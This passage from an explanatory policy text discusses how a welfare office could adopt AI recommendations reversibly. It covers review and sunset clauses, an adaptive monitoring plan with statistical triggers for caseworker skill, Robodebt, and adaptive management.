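- **People can undo the change.** The office can switch off a recommendation system in a day, but replacing 50 dismissed caseworkers could take years.
- **Results arrive quickly.** Wrongful refusals show up within months, while a government's declining interest in its citizens may take decades to notice.
- **People disagree about ends.** They can often agree on a trial when they can't agree on a goal, but they still have to agree on what would count as failure.

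Some parts of AI policy, such as disclosure duties, staffing levels and review procedures, are easy to change and quick to assess. Property rights, the closure of training courses and dependence on a single supplier are harder to reverse. For those, waiting is also risky, because AI adoption continues in the meantime.

### Review clauses in AI law

A review clause is useful only if the review happens before the system under review has changed beyond recognition. If a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70 per cent in a quarter, eightfold in a year and about 4,000-fold in four years. Capability isn't the same as harm, and the welfare office won't delegate eight times as many claims in a year, but evidence about last year's system may be of little use in judging this year's.

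The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These clauses set dates for review, but they don't specify a measure of human influence or a level of it at which anyone must act. The EU revised the Act in July 2026 and postponed duties for high-risk systems, but most of those duties had not yet applied, so there were no results to learn from.

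A sunset clause is stricter because the policy ends unless someone renews it. In 2023, France allowed the police to try software that analyses surveillance video at large events, but only until 31 March 2025. An evaluation committee found that the software detected some things fairly well but was poor at detecting others, such as abandoned bags. The government had already said it wanted to extend the system's use. Parliament voted for an extension, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in April 2025 because it had no proper connection with the bill that contained it. The government then put an extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

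The expiry date forced a public decision and an evaluation. But the law hadn't set an error rate that would end the trial, so supporters could treat mixed results as a reason to continue.

### An adaptive plan for the welfare office

The office could avoid that by agreeing on its response before it sees any results. The figures in this plan are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What the office agrees |
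|---|---|
| Measure | The share of sample claims that caseworkers judge correctly without seeing the AI recommendation, according to an expert panel |
| Baseline | 90 per cent, the average over four quarters before the office delegates more claims |
| Trigger | A score below 86 per cent in any quarter |
| Response | Within three months, caseworkers decide 30 per cent of claims alone instead of 10 per cent, until the score has been at least 89 per cent for two quarters |
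| Review interval | The score every quarter and after each major update to the AI system, and the plan itself every year |
| Who can stop it | An ombudsman outside the ministry can suspend the AI recommendations |

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. With 400 claims a quarter, an office whose true score was still 90 per cent would set off the trigger in fewer than one quarter in 200. With only 100 claims, it would do so in about one quarter in 14, and managers would soon learn to ignore the trigger. If the true score fell to 84 per cent, a sample of 400 would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the decline in any one quarter. These figures assume that claims are independent, so the office would need a bigger sample if errors cluster among a few caseworkers.

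Speed matters as much as accuracy. If the score fell by 2 points a quarter, the quarterly check would probably detect the decline at 84 per cent, and the response would begin at 82. A yearly review would detect it at 82, and if the response took another year to start, the score would by then be 74. Even quarterly checks may be slow, given that endoscopists detected fewer adenomas after only 12 weeks of working with AI.

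The office should also check that its response works. In the first year, it could choose half its teams at random to decide 30 per cent of claims alone, while the others decide 10 per cent. With 800 sample claims in each group, a difference of more than about 3 points between the groups' scores is unlikely to be chance. If the scores don't differ, extra practice at this level may not preserve skill, and the office should look for another response before it needs one.

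The ministry should fund both the monitoring and the response in advance, because adaptive programmes often fail for lack of monitoring and the office can't hire experienced staff quickly. If three experts spend an hour each on every sample claim, and there are 1,600 a year, the monitoring needs the equivalent of about three full-time staff. If the office handles 2,000 claims a month and a caseworker can decide 60 alone, the response needs about seven more caseworkers.

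Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why someone outside the ministry must be able to stop the system. From 2016 to 2020, the government used automated data matching to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It averaged people's annual income over the year, which created false debts for people whose earnings varied. *Where to intervene?*, a textbook chapter from Queensland University of Technology, explains that officials dismissed complaints as isolated cases and ignored internal legal warnings. The government kept the scheme until legal action forced it to stop. Officials might ignore an ombudsman too, so the welfare office's permission to use its system should lapse automatically if the office doesn't publish its score.

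### Combining the two approaches

Holling, in *Lessons from Active Adaptive Management Experience*, recommends an overall goal so large that nobody can fully reach it, together with a first step that is simple and doable. Successes and failures at each step then shape the next one. A group could combine this with Meadows' levels as follows:

1. **Sort proposals by how hard they are to undo.** The same test applies to AI adoption itself, including plans to dismiss staff, close courses or scrap the old system.
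2. **Look for a reversible version of each irreversible step.** To protect fish larvae in the Hudson River, campaigners wanted power plants to build cooling towers, which could cost $1 billion. Walters preferred first coordinating the plants' refuelling shutdowns, for several million dollars a year, to learn how much the plants affected the fish. Similarly, the welfare office could move caseworkers to other duties for six months, with a right to return, before deciding whether to dismiss anyone.
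3. **Try reversible steps at several levels.** With 40 similar offices, a ministry could randomly choose ten to publish how often objections succeed (level 6), ten to reserve some claims for people (level 5) and ten to judge managers on wrongful refusals (level 3), leaving ten unchanged. This would also begin to test Meadows' ranking, by comparing effects across levels.
4. **Make each step large enough to show an effect.** If a useful trial would be too big for one office, run it across a region.
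5. **Watch how quickly people recover from small setbacks.** If a loop takes a month to go round and has a gain of 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in a month. At a gain of 0.9 this takes nearly seven months, and at 0.95 more than 13. Recovery that keeps getting slower is therefore a warning that a tipping point may be near, although staff shortages or a harder caseload could also explain it.
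6. **Keep irreversible steps for loops near a tipping point.** They make sense when a trial would take longer than the time left, as when the last course that trains caseworkers is about to close. The group then has to act on its best model, and should prefer the option that does least harm if the model is wrong. Guaranteeing the course's funding for ten years might waste money, but letting it close could leave nobody able to teach the next caseworkers.
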